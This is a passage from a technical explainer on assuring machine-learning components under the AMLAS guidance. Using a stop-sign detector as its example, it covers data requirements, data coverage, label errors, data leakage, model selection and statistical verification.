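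DR4 requires balance between the classes but not between the conditions within each class. A thousand images of every sign would satisfy it even if all the stop signs were photographed in sunshine. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, which doctors would use for both sexes although 93.6% of its training data came from male patients. Balancing the classes can also lead to more false detections, which SR2 limits. Stop signs are much rarer on real roads than speed limit signs, so a model trained on equal numbers of each may detect stop signs too readily.

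"Viable" is the difficult word in DR5. The team has to list the combinations it rules out and give a reason for each. It could wrongly rule out glare in the dark, for example, if it overlooked oncoming headlights.

In the justification report [M], the team explains why these requirements are good enough. No data set can guarantee a safe model, so the team only has to show that data of this kind makes it possible to build a model that meets [H]. Hawkins and colleagues expect expert review and perhaps statistical analysis. A simple way to start is to check which data requirement serves each requirement from Stages 1 and 2. For the stop-sign detector, this check shows that neither MLR2 nor DR1 to DR5 mentions distance, although SR1 applies to signs up to 80 metres away. A team could therefore satisfy DR5 entirely with signs photographed from 10 metres. A further requirement could set a minimum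 number of images for each of four distance bands.

### Activity 7: three data sets and a log

The team then produces three separate data sets.

| Data set | Who gathers it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Development data [N] | Development team | Training and tuning |
| Internal test data [O] | Development team, which keeps it out of training | Comparing candidate models |
| Verification data [P] | People outside the development team | Provoking failures in the model chosen for release |

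ML practitioners use part of [N] for tuning and call it the "validation set". This term is unrelated to the validation of data in Activity 8.

Hawkins's version of the example uses about 52,000 camera images from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, and the team sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. If the images come from video, one frame of a sign may go into the development data [N] and the next into the internal test data [O]. The model has then in effect already trained on the test image, and the internal results will look too good. It is safer to divide the data by physical sign or by journey.

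Hawkins and colleagues divide the work of producing data into collection, preprocessing and augmentation. Many different data sets could satisfy the same requirements, so the team keeps a data generation log [Q] of the decisions it made during each activity.

Data collection means recording new data or reusing existing data. The log should identify the source and equipment and explain why data from a different setting is still valid. For example, a team may film from an experimental car that handles differently from the production model, assuming that the difference does not affect how the video shows the distance to the vehicle ahead. If some of the data comes from a simulator, the log must include the simulator's configuration so that others can repeat the run. The simulator may also need its own approval process.

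**Preprocessing** turns raw data into a form a model can learn from. It includes scaling pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, removing noise, filling in missing values and adding labels. The log should give a reason for each step, because even a routine step can remove information that matters for safety. Clinical records often lack 30% to 80% of their values. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a team that uses linear regression to estimate missing blood pressures from patients' ages. The estimates are typical for each patient's age, so a patient with dangerously high pressure will look normal. A reviewer can spot this only if the log describes the method.

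**Augmentation** adds artificial samples where real ones are too rare, dangerous or expensive to gather. A cancer classifier that must tolerate X-rays rotated by up to 15 degrees can train on copies rotated in one-degree steps. Rotating each X-ray in both directions gives 30 extra images, but they all show the same patient. In the stop-sign example, Hawkins uses simple mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain, then checks a random sample of the results. The team has to justify in the log the claim that the artificial conditions reflect real ones. For example, generated rain may include streaks in the air but omit drops on the lens. The log should also link each artificial image to its original, so that both end up in the same data set.

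### Why another team gathers the verification data

Developers want data that represents normal operation because they are trying to build a model that works, whereas verifiers are trying to make it fail. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car using its high beam in fog and rain, on an icy road, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Each condition is within the operating domain, but they rarely occur together, so data gathered to represent ordinary driving will probably never include this scene.

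The verifiers keep their samples secret so that the developers can't tune the model to them. Suppose the verifiers find that the detector misses a stop sign covered in ivy. If the developers get the photograph and add it to the training data, the next model will probably find that sign but may still miss signs behind scaffolding or parked vans. It is better for the verifiers to describe the class of failure ("signs with the left half hidden") and withhold the image. Even a description reveals something about the samples, so after several rounds the verifiers will need new images.

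Paterson and colleagues build the stop-sign verification set from images at the extremes of each range, plus combinations that human drivers or earlier automated systems find difficult, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign together. Where no real image exists, they alter existing ones, which could undermine the separation between development and verification data. The originals must come from outside [N] and [O], because the developers have seen the images in those sets. And if both teams use the same software to add fog, the model may do well only because it has learned how that software renders fog.

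Verification data should be accurate and relevant, but Paterson and colleagues say that it need not be balanced or complete, since it deliberately overrepresents hard cases. Under version 1 of the guidance, however, the team should check all three data sets against the data requirements. The simplest solution is to state in [L] which requirements apply to which set. Because of the extra hard cases, the failure rate on verification data is not an estimate of the failure rate on the road. Stage 5 covers the sample sizes needed for a statistical claim.

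### Activity 8: checking the data

In Activity 8, the team checks the data sets against the data requirements [L], justifies every discrepancy and records the validation results [S]. Version 1 first lists only relevance, completeness and balance as properties to check, but it later explains how to check accuracy too, and the argument pattern requires results for all four.

The published checks for the stop-sign detector are brief illustrations, and several would need strengthening in a real project. For DR1, Paterson and colleagues state that the camera used to collect the images differs from the car's but has comparable performance and the same resolution. Equal resolution is not enough, because the size of a sign in pixels also depends on the field of view. For DR2, the team removes German signs that do not apply in the UK. Removing them doesn't add any missing British signs, and traffic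 in the remaining images still drives on the right. For DR4, the team merges the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs. Merging is reasonable if the car responds to all wildlife warnings the same way, but DR4 requires equal numbers for every sign, so the team should amend the requirement.

Completeness takes the most work. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate it with a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes, where the data must cover:

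- seven times of day: early morning, mid morning, noon, late afternoon, evening, late evening and night;
- seven kinds of weather: clear, and light or heavy rain, fog or snow;
- eight levels of occlusion (the part of the sign that is hidden), from 0% to 70% in steps of 10.

That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, or cells. To find the empty cells, the team tags each image with its class, time, weather and occlusion, then counts the images in each cell. In the guidance's example, one empty cell is a 40 mph sign in light rain, early in the morning, with 50% hidden. The team should count separately for [N] and [O], because a cell with images only in the test data contributes nothing to training.

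The choice of categories can hide gaps in the data. In this example, an image taken at 2 p.m. doesn't clearly fit any category, and no cell combines rain with fog. Finer categories help, but they quickly increase the number of cells.

| Categories | Cells |
|---|---|
| As in the guidance | 16,856 |
| Occlusion in steps of 5% (15 levels) | 31,605 |
| Also time of day by the hour (24 levels) | 108,360 |
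| Also four distance bands | 433,440 |

A set of 52,000 images averages about three per cell in the first row and could fill at most 12% of the cells in the last row. The same limit affects DR5, because MLR2 has 1,728 combinations of conditions, but 52,000 images spread equally over 43 classes include only about 1,200 images of stop signs. These can't cover every combination unless the team rules out nearly a third as not viable. The published check finds too few images with heavy rain, and the team adds artificial ones. This corrects one level of one feature but doesn't show how many combinations are missing.

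A less demanding check is to require every *pair* of values to occur at least once. This is achievable because the guidance's categories have only 1,107 pairs. But a data set can include every pairing of fog, darkness and occlusion without having an image with all three, the combination that Paterson and colleagues single out for verification.

Another approach is to remove cells that can't occur. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Two aircraft far apart in altitude can still come into conflict if their close encounter is nearly a minute away, but not if it is only a few seconds away. Rules like this cut the space by roughly 60%, and the method then lists the uncovered cells so that engineers can simulate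 them. These rules follow from the laws of motion, but there is no equation for which kinds of weather, foliage and damage can occur together on a road. Stefani and colleagues also acknowledge that one data point is enough to cover a cell but does not guarantee correct behaviour there.

### Full cells with the wrong proportions

A data set can fill almost every cell and still have most of its samples in the wrong place. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

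D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the share of the data that should fall into bin x and Q(x) is the share that does. D is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose 70% of a car's driving takes place in normal light, 20% in bright light and 10% in the dark, while the images divide 90%, 9% and 1%. All three bins contain images, but D is about 0.21. On the paper's scale, a value between 0.15 and 0.30 calls for mitigation or targeted sampling, and 0.5 or more is a fail.

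The paper applies this to 1.97 million rows of simulated aircraft encounters. For the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the data fills about 90% of the bins. But most of the data lies within 500 feet of zero, while the target is spread over 2,800 feet either way, and D is 1.04. By a second measure, Cramér's V, the same data is "good". The thresholds are rules of thumb, and the targets are expert assumptions. The experiments also had another purpose, so the result demonstrates the method without showing that the data is inadequate.

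The mismatch also isn't obviously bad. Aircraft at similar altitudes are the most likely to collide, so a safety engineer might want extra data on them. In AMLAS terms this is a question of balance, and a team should state in [L] which distribution it wants, why, and how it will measure the fit. If it chooses the measure after seeing the data, it can pick one that the data passes.

### Justifying a gap

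Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have incomplete data, but they require evidence of where the gaps are and why they do not make the system unsafe. One of their examples is a young child running in front of a fast car, which nobody can reasonably film. That difficulty justifies the missing data, but the car still has to deal with the situation. The rarity of a combination of conditions is likewise a poor justification for a gap, because rare events cause many of the accidents that the safety case is about.

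An invented entry in [S] for the stop-sign detector could read:

> No image shows a half-hidden stop sign in heavy fog in the dark. The collection team drove for two winters and found none. The development data has at least 100 images for each pair of these conditions, and the detector meets MLR1 on test images of each pair. In heavy fog the car travels at no more than 20 mph and can brake comfortably within 14 metres, so a detection at 25 metres is early enough. The verification team will use artificial images to test all three conditions together. The safety engineer has accepted the gap until the first winter's data from the road is available.

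A reviewer can check every sentence of this entry. It relies on test results from Stage 4 and on a speed limit that belongs in the system description [C], so the team can't complete it when it first finds the gap. If the test results or the speed limit change, someone has to reopen the entry.

### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels affect both the model and its test results. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues in which three specialists first graded each retinal image separately, and the majority decided the label. The same specialists then settled the labels by adjudication. With the adjudicated labels, the same ML model made 30% fewer errors (for example, 7% instead of 10%). The guidance doesn't make clear whether the new labels improved the model or only the scoring, but either would change a safety case.

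For object detectors, missing labels are a bigger problem than wrong ones. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used image collections. Annotators went over each image three times to mark every object, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged the class of each object. The number of labelled objects rose by 60% in KITTI and 5% in Cityscapes, both collections of street scenes. The KITTI increase was partly due to the new labels covering regions that the original labels had deliberately ignored. Wrong classes were rare in all four collections.

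Most of the missing objects were small. In KITTI, missing labels amounted to 57% of the original number of objects, but only 2.4% when Penquitt and colleagues counted just the objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and that annotators clearly agreed on. A stop-sign detector, however, has to find signs that appear smaller than this. With the camera assumed in Stage 2, a 75-centimetre sign reaches 40 pixels only at about 19 metres, and a car at 45 mph has to start braking at 67 metres. So the signs that matter most for safety are the size that annotators most easily overlook. The rates for cars and pedestrians in KITTI don't transfer directly to road signs, so a team has to measure the rate in its own data.

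Missing labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is. Suppose the annotators overlook 10% of the signs and the detector misses all of those too. A measured detection rate of 95% then means a true rate of 85.5%, because the overlooked signs are never counted. If the detector does find them, each correct detection is counted as a false alarm.

The published check for DR3 is to train the annotators and inspect a random sample from the labelled sets. A sample of boxes cannot reveal a sign that has no box, so the reviewer needs to search whole images. The reviewer should also work without seeing the existing labels. Penquitt and colleagues found that people tended to accept a class proposed by the software in some datasets, though the effect was weak or absent in KITTI.

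Labelling errors can also start outside the company that builds the model. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) examines how they arise and spread through the automotive supply chain, based on a study with six companies and four research institutes. It classifies annotation errors, and practitioners found the classification useful for tracing causes and reviewing suppliers. A team that buys its labels could use such a classification in the contract and record the error rates in [S].

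### Dimensions that nobody listed

These completeness checks all start from a list of dimensions, and the main objection to Stage 3 is that nobody can write a complete list. The stop-sign example supports this objection, because its six features omit distance, snow, dirt on the lens, motion blur and the background behind the sign. A team could have images in every cell and still have none of a red sign against a red brick wall.

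Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, agree that descriptions of operating conditions are often incomplete when experts write them early in a project. The range of a single parameter can be obvious, but how parameters affect each other, for instance through the weather, is almost impossible to define in advance. They instead derive the conditions from recorded data, and a new condition counts as inside the operating domain if it is close enough to the recorded points. This can reveal combinations that the experts did not expect, but only among parameters that someone chose to record. If no sensor or label captures dirt on the lens, the method can't show that dirt matters.

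Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a complete set of inputs is not possible for a vision system in an open world, and that how to assure the completeness of an ODD is still a research question. AMLAS makes omissions easier to find by requiring the team to write down and justify its list of dimensions, so that outsiders can challenge it. Failures in later stages can also lead the team to add new dimensions.

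The independent verification data is the strongest part of this reply, provided that the verifiers look beyond the list. Most of the published stop-sign set consists of extreme values and difficult combinations of listed features, which are unlikely to expose an unlisted one. The verifiers therefore also need images gathered without reference to the list, such as images of every stop sign along a random selection of routes. They can then look for what the signs the model missed have in common. If several stand in front of brick walls, the team has found a new dimension. If a second set of routes reveals nothing new, that is some evidence that the list is nearly complete for roads of that kind in that season, but little evidence about other roads or the following winter.

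## Stage 4: training and choosing the model

In Activity 10, the developers create candidate models from the development data [N]. In Activity 11, they test the candidates on the internal test data [O] and select one. The stage produces the ML model [V], a model development log [U] and the internal test results [X]. Activity 12 fills in the learning argument pattern. In Activity 11, Version 1 mislabels the internal test data as [H] and the selected model as [M].

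### Creating candidates

The first step is to choose a type of model. For medical prognosis from a small number of measurements, Hawkins and colleagues suggest decision trees or random forests, partly because clinicians can see the basis for each result. Camera images usually need a deep neural network, which learns its own features from the pixels. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO ("you only look once"), a family of object detectors that other teams have used in automated driving. That earlier use is a good reason to try YOLO, but it doesn't show that YOLO can detect a sign nine pixels wide.

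The developers then tune the hyperparameters, which are settings they choose themselves, such as the number of layers or the size of each training step. Each combination of settings produces a new candidate model. Training also involves chance, so two runs with the same settings produce different models. In the stop-sign example, the team starts from the weights of a model built for an automated truck. It adds image mix-up, which blends pairs of training images, and a schedule that changes the step size during training. If nobody has combined these techniques before, the team has to show that they work together.

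### Overfitting

A model overfits when it learns accidental details of the development data and then performs poorly on new inputs. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model trained on real and simulated recordings to separate safe from hazardous situations. The real data contains sensor noise, the simulated data contains image artefacts, and the model adjusts its boundary between the two classes to fit both. Worse, because most of the hazardous scenes come from the simulator, the model could learn to treat the artefacts as the sign of danger. It would then score well in development but miss real hazards.

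A high score on the development data is therefore almost no evidence of safety. The usual countermeasures to overfitting are cross-validation (training repeatedly with a different part of the data left out), penalties for complexity, and early stopping. In the guidance's sample log entry on early stopping, training ends when "the loss associated with model learning" has levelled off for ten iterations. If that means the loss on the training images, it can level off long after overfitting has begun. The log should state that the team monitored the loss on images kept out of training.

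### Leakage

Data leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the development process. Overfitting makes a model worse, and leakage prevents testers from detecting this.

For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker. All six who worked on data or models had encountered leakage, though those who encountered it in industry caught it before production. Most blamed the way they had split the data. One had pooled the images from several vehicles and assigned 70% to training at random. Another found that the training and evaluation sets contained the same location, filmed in opposite directions.

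Hawkins's 52,000 images of German traffic signs, in 43 classes, resemble a public collection described on Ruhr University Bochum's *GTSRB dataset* page, where the training images come in groups of 30, each showing one physical sign. If a team holds back 20% of such images at random, each test image has on average 23 images of the same sign in the development data. Splitting by physical sign prevents this overlap, but the roughly 240 test images per class then show only about eight different signs.

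Even when the training and test data contain different signs, those signs may be on the same street. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an experiment on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose training and test data cover the same places. The measured performance of mapping models dropped significantly when the researchers separated the data geographically.

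The engineers whom Babu and colleagues interviewed often noticed leakage because a result was suspiciously good, such as high performance in conditions with few training images. Some also compare images automatically or group them by GPS position. These checks are useful, but an image comparison that finds no leakage is weak evidence that there is none. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) tested one such comparison on flipped, rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of images. With the threshold set to avoid false matches, it found only 16% of the copies.

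### The model development log

The log [U] has to document and justify every key decision, including the choice of tool chain, and explain how each affects the model's performance or robustness. A poor entry for the stop-sign detector might read:

> Trained YOLO from existing weights. Tuned the hyperparameters until results were good. Threshold 0.5. mAP 0.93.

Nobody could repeat this work or tell whether "results" means results on the internal test data. An invented better entry:

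> Candidate 1 is a medium-sized YOLO, starting from truck weights, version 3. We split version 6 of the development data by physical sign and kept one fifth of the signs for tuning. We used a batch size of 32, an initial learning rate of 0.01 and random seed 11; the software versions are in file env-47. Training stopped after 62 passes because the loss on the tuning images had not improved for ten. We chose a threshold of 0.5 because, on the tuning images, 0.4 gave false detections in 1.3% of frames (SR2 allows less than 1%) and 0.6 missed the sign in 5.8% (SR1 allows 5%). We rejected the large YOLO because it needs 80 ms per frame on the car's computer, where the limit is 67 ms. We also rejected mirrored training images, because mirroring turns "keep left" into "keep right". Half-hidden signs are a known weakness. We did not use the internal test data for any of these choices.

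The rejected options show what the team compared its choice with and help developers work out which decision to change when a model fails.

A real log is available for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the developers used the small version of YOLOv5 without pretrained weights and trained it for ten passes with a batch size of 8. They kept the frames of each video sequence together when they split the data. They chose a threshold of 0.448 on 27,843 images held out for tuning, to satisfy a limit of 0.1% false positives per image "with a safety margin". This log is much better than the poor entry above, but it gives no reason for stopping after ten passes. Its only figure for false positives is the limit, so a reviewer can't tell how large the margin is.

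### Choosing among the candidates

Several candidate models may meet the requirements, and the best on one measure, such as accuracy, is often not the best on another, such as speed. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four large language models on voice commands to a car. Some replies took under 0.1 seconds, but some models that are stronger at other tasks took many seconds, which is too long for steering.

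One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front, and the team should choose from these. Paterson and colleagues compare candidates by missed signs and false detections. Hawkins's version of the example plots mAP instead, which hides the trade-off between the two.

The three candidates below are invented. The test set contains 2,000 approaches to a stop sign, with ten frames from each, all recorded while the car could still brake comfortably. It also has 100,000 frames without a stop sign. The limit on missed signs is 0.005 per approach, as in the Stage 2 example, and the time limit follows from 15 frames per second.

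| | Limit | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the model misses the sign | 5% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Signs missed over the whole approach | 10 | 4 | 18 | 20 |
| Frames with a false detection | below 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Time per frame | 67 ms | 55 ms | 30 ms | 40 ms |

Candidate 2 dominates candidate 3, so candidate 3 is eliminated. Candidate 1 misses fewer signs than candidate 2, but it is slower and makes more false detections, so neither dominates the other. A weighted score could favour either, depending on the weights.

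The team should choose Candidate 1 because it is within every limit, while Candidate 2 misses 18 signs and the limit is 10. Candidate 2 exceeds the limit because its misses cluster on the same signs. Its speed doesn't make up for this, since both models meet the deadline and the spare time has no safety value unless another component uses it. The team should also check Candidate 1's position error against SR3 and count how often its false detections would actually stop the car.

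If both had passed, the team would have to compare the harm from a missed sign with the harm from an unnecessary stop. This comparison depends on the vehicle and its surroundings, so the safety engineer should take part in the decision.

### Moving the decision threshold

It would be too early to reject candidate 2 yet. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the software reports only boxes that score above a threshold. Candidate 2 has few false detections, so a lower threshold might find more signs while keeping the number of false detections acceptable. Each row of this table is a *confusion matrix*, a count of right and wrong answers by type, for candidate 2 at one threshold. The last column shows the signs missed over a whole approach.

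| Threshold | Sign present, reported | Sign present, missed | No sign, false detection | No sign, none reported | Signs missed over the approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 18,500 | 1,500 | 100 | 99,900 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 19,100 | 900 | 300 | 99,700 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 19,360 | 640 | 700 | 99,300 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 19,500 | 500 | 1,600 | 98,400 | 11 |

At 0.3, the model still misses 11 signs and makes false detections in 1.6% of frames. Raising the threshold cannot reduce the number of missed signs, and lowering it cannot reduce the number of false detections. No threshold satisfies both limits, so the team can reject candidate 2. Candidate 3 needs the same check, because a model that another dominates at one threshold may do better at a different one.

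A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve graphs the same trade-off by plotting the share of signs found against the rate of false alarms for every threshold. Hawkins and colleagues show one for a model that sorts retinal patients by urgency, with eight specialists as individual points. Specialists below or to the right of the curve do worse than the model. The curve doesn't show which mistakes are serious, so a confusion matrix accompanies it. The model classed 13 urgent cases as routine, and one of the specialists did this 20 times.

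### What the internal test results must contain

Artefact [X] records how the model performed on [O] and whether the results are sufficient for the ML safety requirements [H]. The measures have to suit those requirements, so the stop-sign results must cover the conditions in MLR2 as well as the overall mAP. It is good practice to state how many physical signs each percentage is based on, the exact versions of the model and data, and how many times the team has already used the test set.

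The last figure matters because repeated testing rewards luck. Suppose a team has 20 candidates that each truly miss 0.7% of signs, which is over the 0.5% limit. On 2,000 approaches, such a model misses 14 signs on average, but about 18% of the time it will miss ten or fewer and pass. If the candidates' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.98.

Models trained on the same data tend to make the same errors, so the real chance is lower, but it is still more than 18%. The team would then select an unsafe model because it scored well by chance on this test set.

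The best protection is to tune settings and thresholds on part of the development data and use [O] only for the few remaining candidates. One engineer in the carmaker study blamed leakage on constantly re-splitting the data, which leaves no valid test set, and another wanted a fixed evaluation set from entirely different locations. But a fixed set also becomes less reliable as the team makes decisions based on its results. A team can add images from newly recorded places to [O] and move the old images to [N], as long as no images move from [N] to [O]. The independent tests in Stage 5 provide a further check.

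### When no candidate passes

Version 1 gives no rule for deciding whether to go back to the data or the requirements, but the pattern of failures usually helps.

- **The model does well on [N] and poorly on [O].** It has probably overfitted. The developers can try a simpler model or stronger countermeasures first, then collect more varied data.
- **The failures share a condition.** The team collects more images of that condition, as in the guidance's example of bright sunlight.
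- **The model does poorly even on [N].** The labels may be wrong or the model too simple. If neither is the case, the requirement may be impossible with these inputs, as SR3 probably is for distant signs seen by a single camera. The team then has to reopen the requirement or add another sensor.

When a requirement is reopened, the safety engineer has to find another way to control the hazard, such as a lower speed in fog, rather than lower 0.90 to whatever the best candidate achieved.

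The sunlight example also involves data leakage, though the guidance doesn't point this out. The developers found the weakness by examining failed images from the internal test data [O], and a footnote in the same chapter defines letting the development process see that data as leakage. The investigation is still worthwhile, but the next round needs fresh sunlit test images.

### Pretrained models

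According to the University of York's *2.3.2 Sufficiency of the learning process*, training a complex model can take weeks on many processors, so developers have a strong incentive to start from an existing one. Paterson and colleagues justify starting from the truck model's weights by saying that the two vehicles meet similar driving scenes. They add that this speeds up learning without compromising the safety requirements, but offer no evidence specific to the weights.

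Stage 3 applies only to data that the team controls, so its requirements, logs and checks don't cover the images that shaped the truck model. Feakins and colleagues describe a more extreme version of this problem for large language models in vehicles, where the carmaker controls neither the training data nor the training decisions. The carmaker can no longer trace the model from data collection to testing, so choosing the model and monitoring it in use become more important.

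For common conditions, there are plenty of test images, so it is reasonable to judge the finished model by its test results, however it was built. This is much less reasonable for rare conditions, which have few test images, so the safety case relies more on knowing how the team built the model.

The tests may also be compromised, because the earlier model may have trained on the test images. Ramos and colleagues examined seven widely used image collections and found that every benchmark shared images with the large collections used for pretraining. Up to 10% of a benchmark's images had leaked, which usually inflated the results. They also report that the developers of CLIP, a widely used image model, found no substantial overlap with benchmarks created after their training data was complete. A team can likewise film its test images after the release of the weights it starts from. It can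 also ask the supplier for a list of data sources, or train one candidate from scratch for comparison. SMIRK's developers avoided the problem by using no pretrained weights, but their simulated world contains at most one pedestrian, always in clear daylight.

### Training tools

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive guidance on AI safety, shifts attention from the implementation to data and tooling. AMLAS devotes a stage to data, but for training tools it requires only a justification in [U] and does not explain what a good one would contain.

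Tool errors can be hard to notice. YOLO expects class numbers to start from zero. If a conversion script starts from one, every label in the 43-class sign data shifts by one class. Training still works, and if the same script prepares [O], the test results look normal. The car's software, which uses the correct numbering, then misreads every sign. To catch such errors, someone outside the training team can write a separate scoring program, and a reviewer can compare a few dozen outputs with the original images. Repeating a training run from its log would show whether the log is complete, although the new model will rarely be identical to the old one.

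## Stage 5: verifying the model

In Activity 13, verifiers check the chosen model [V] against the ML safety requirements [H]. They can test it on the verification data [P], which the developers have never seen, and can try to prove mathematically that it has certain properties. They record the outcomes in the verification results [Z] and explain their methods in a verification log [AA]. Activity 14 is to fill in the verification argument pattern.

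Hawkins and colleagues require at least one verification activity for each ML safety requirement. The stop-sign detector has two such requirements, MLR1 and MLR2, and both set a limit on mean average precision (mAP). A team could therefore meet the minimum with two mAP measurements and never check whether the detector places signs within 1.2 metres, because that limit belongs to the allocated requirement SR3. Verifiers who know the true position of each sign should test SR3 directly. They should also count missed signs and false detections for SR1 and SR2.

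### Independence and records

The more critical the model, the more independent its verification has to be. AMLAS has no scale for this, so the team has to propose a level of independence and justify it. Missing a stop sign can kill someone, so people outside the team that built the detector need to verify it.

Verifiers who use separate data can still depend on the developers in other ways. If they use the developers' scoring program, they inherit its errors, such as class numbers that are off by one. If the developers suggest which conditions to test, they will leave out the ones they never thought of. Proofs need independence too, because whoever chooses the range of inputs for a proof can choose one where the proof succeeds.

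| | Results [Z] | Log [AA] |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Outcome for each requirement, number of different signs, failures, conditions covered | Reason for each test, its range and settings, and how the team kept the data from the developers |
| Proofs | Properties proved, counterexamples, undecided cases | Tools and the reason for choosing them, and how each requirement became a formal property |

The results have to make sense to a safety engineer, as in "misses signs when dirt covers a fifth of the lens" rather than "fails at blur level 7". Paterson and colleagues label [AA] "Verification Data Justification" in the diagrams of their 2025 article but still call it a log in the text.

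### Where to test

The verification results ([Z]) have to show how well the tests cover the dimensions of variation and their combinations, so the verifiers need the coverage grid from Stage 3 again. They should focus on the edges of each range and on conditions already known to cause problems.

Evenly spaced tests can miss a narrow band of failures. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that predicts a car's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and precipitation. The network is safe at every test value except three, and the verifiers may need more data around those three to find exactly when it fails. Suppose it is safe at −4 °C and 4 °C but unsafe at 0 °C. Further tests at −2 °C and 2 °C, then at −1 °C and 1 °C, would show how wide the unsafe band is. If the original tests had skipped 0 °C, they would have missed the band.

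Artificial changes to an image should correspond to something that happens to a real camera. Dirt on a lens blurs part of the image, so testers can increase the blur in steps until the detector fails, then work out how much dirt produces that blur. The tool DeepRoad can generate realistic driving scenes in conditions that nobody has filmed, but these scenes carry the same risk as the generated rain in Stage 3.

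Two other tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest, record which of a network's artificial neurons the test images activate. Programmers similarly measure which lines of code their tests run, but Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is loose. A neuron that has been active in one test may still contribute to a wrong answer when combined with different neurons, so the measure is more useful for finding unusual images to test than as evidence that the model meets a requirement.

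### How many tests are enough

Suppose the detector fails on a proportion *p* of approaches to a stop sign. If the verifiers choose *n* approaches independently and at random, the probability that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a failure rate of *p* or more with confidence 1 − α, they need enough tests to bring this probability down to α:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Failure rate to exclude | Tests without failure, at 95% confidence |
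|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number is roughly 3/*p*. The 0.5% row matches the limit on missed signs per approach in the Stage 2 example. "95% confidence" means that a model with a failure rate of *p* or more would pass every test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the model has a 95% probability of being safe.

A good model can fail this kind of test. A detector that truly fails on 1% of approaches has only a 55% chance of passing 59 tests in a row. If it fails one, the verifiers can't run another 59 and report only the batch without failures, so it is better to plan for some failures. One failure in 93 tests, or two in 124, supports the same 5% claim as none in 59, provided the verifiers fixed the number of tests beforehand.

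This also affects the pass mark in the Stage 4 example, which allowed ten missed signs in 2,000 approaches. Ten misses give a best estimate of exactly 0.5%, and the true rate could easily be higher. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.5%, the verifiers can accept at most four misses.

### The cost of testing every cell

A detector can have a low average failure rate and still fail nearly every time in one condition. The obvious remedy is to run 59 tests in every cell of the coverage grid.

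| Grid | Cells | Images to exclude 5% per cell | Images to exclude 1% per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance's grid, stop signs only | 392 | 23,128 | 117,208 |
| Combinations in MLR2 | 1,728 | 101,952 | 516,672 |
| Guidance's grid, all 43 classes | 16,856 | 994,504 | 5,039,944 |
| The same with hourly times, finer occlusion and four distance bands | 433,440 | 25,572,960 | 129,598,560 |

The third row needs about 19 times as many images as the whole German collection of 52,000. The second row needs 101,952 separate encounters with a stop sign. At 200 signs per 1,000 miles, a test car would have to drive about 510,000 miles, even if every sign supplied a missing combination.

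Even then, the result would be weaker than it looks, because the tests in each cell have a 5% chance of misleading the verifiers. If the true failure rate were 5% in all 1,728 cells, about 84 would pass by luck. Claiming 95% confidence for all the cells jointly would take 204 tests in each, or 352,512 in total.

Testing every *value* 59 times takes far fewer images. Each image has a value for all six features in MLR2, and no feature has more than four values, so 236 images can be enough. This would show, for instance, that the detector works in heavy fog on average over the other conditions in the test, but not that it works in heavy fog in the dark. A sensible plan is to test every value this way, then use the remaining tests for the combinations that are most dangerous or that the car will encounter most often.

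### When the formula holds

- **Each test is independent.** At 15 frames per second, 59 frames take four seconds and may all show one sign. They are much closer to one test than to 59.
- **The sample is random.** The verification set favours difficult cases, so a statistical claim needs a second, random set that represents the conditions in the claim.
- **The verifiers recognise every failure.** If the labels omit small signs, a missed sign can count as a success.
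- **The model and its surroundings stay the same.** After retraining or a change of camera, the count starts again from zero.

The formula also needs a clear pass or fail for each test. An mAP of 0.90 describes a whole set of images, so no single image can pass or fail it, and the verifiers can't use the formula to show that the detector meets MLR1. The formula does work for individual errors, such as a missed sign or a position more than 1.2 metres out. For mAP, the verifiers can estimate the uncertainty by recalculating the score many times on random selections of the signs in the test set.

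### Weighting failures by how often they matter

A random sample of ordinary driving will contain little fog, and a set of difficult cases will contain too much. One way to combine the two is to measure the failure rate in each condition, then weight it by how often the car meets that condition. In this invented example, fog accounts for 1% of the signs and more than half of the failures:

| Condition | Share of signs met | Failure rate | Contribution |
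|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
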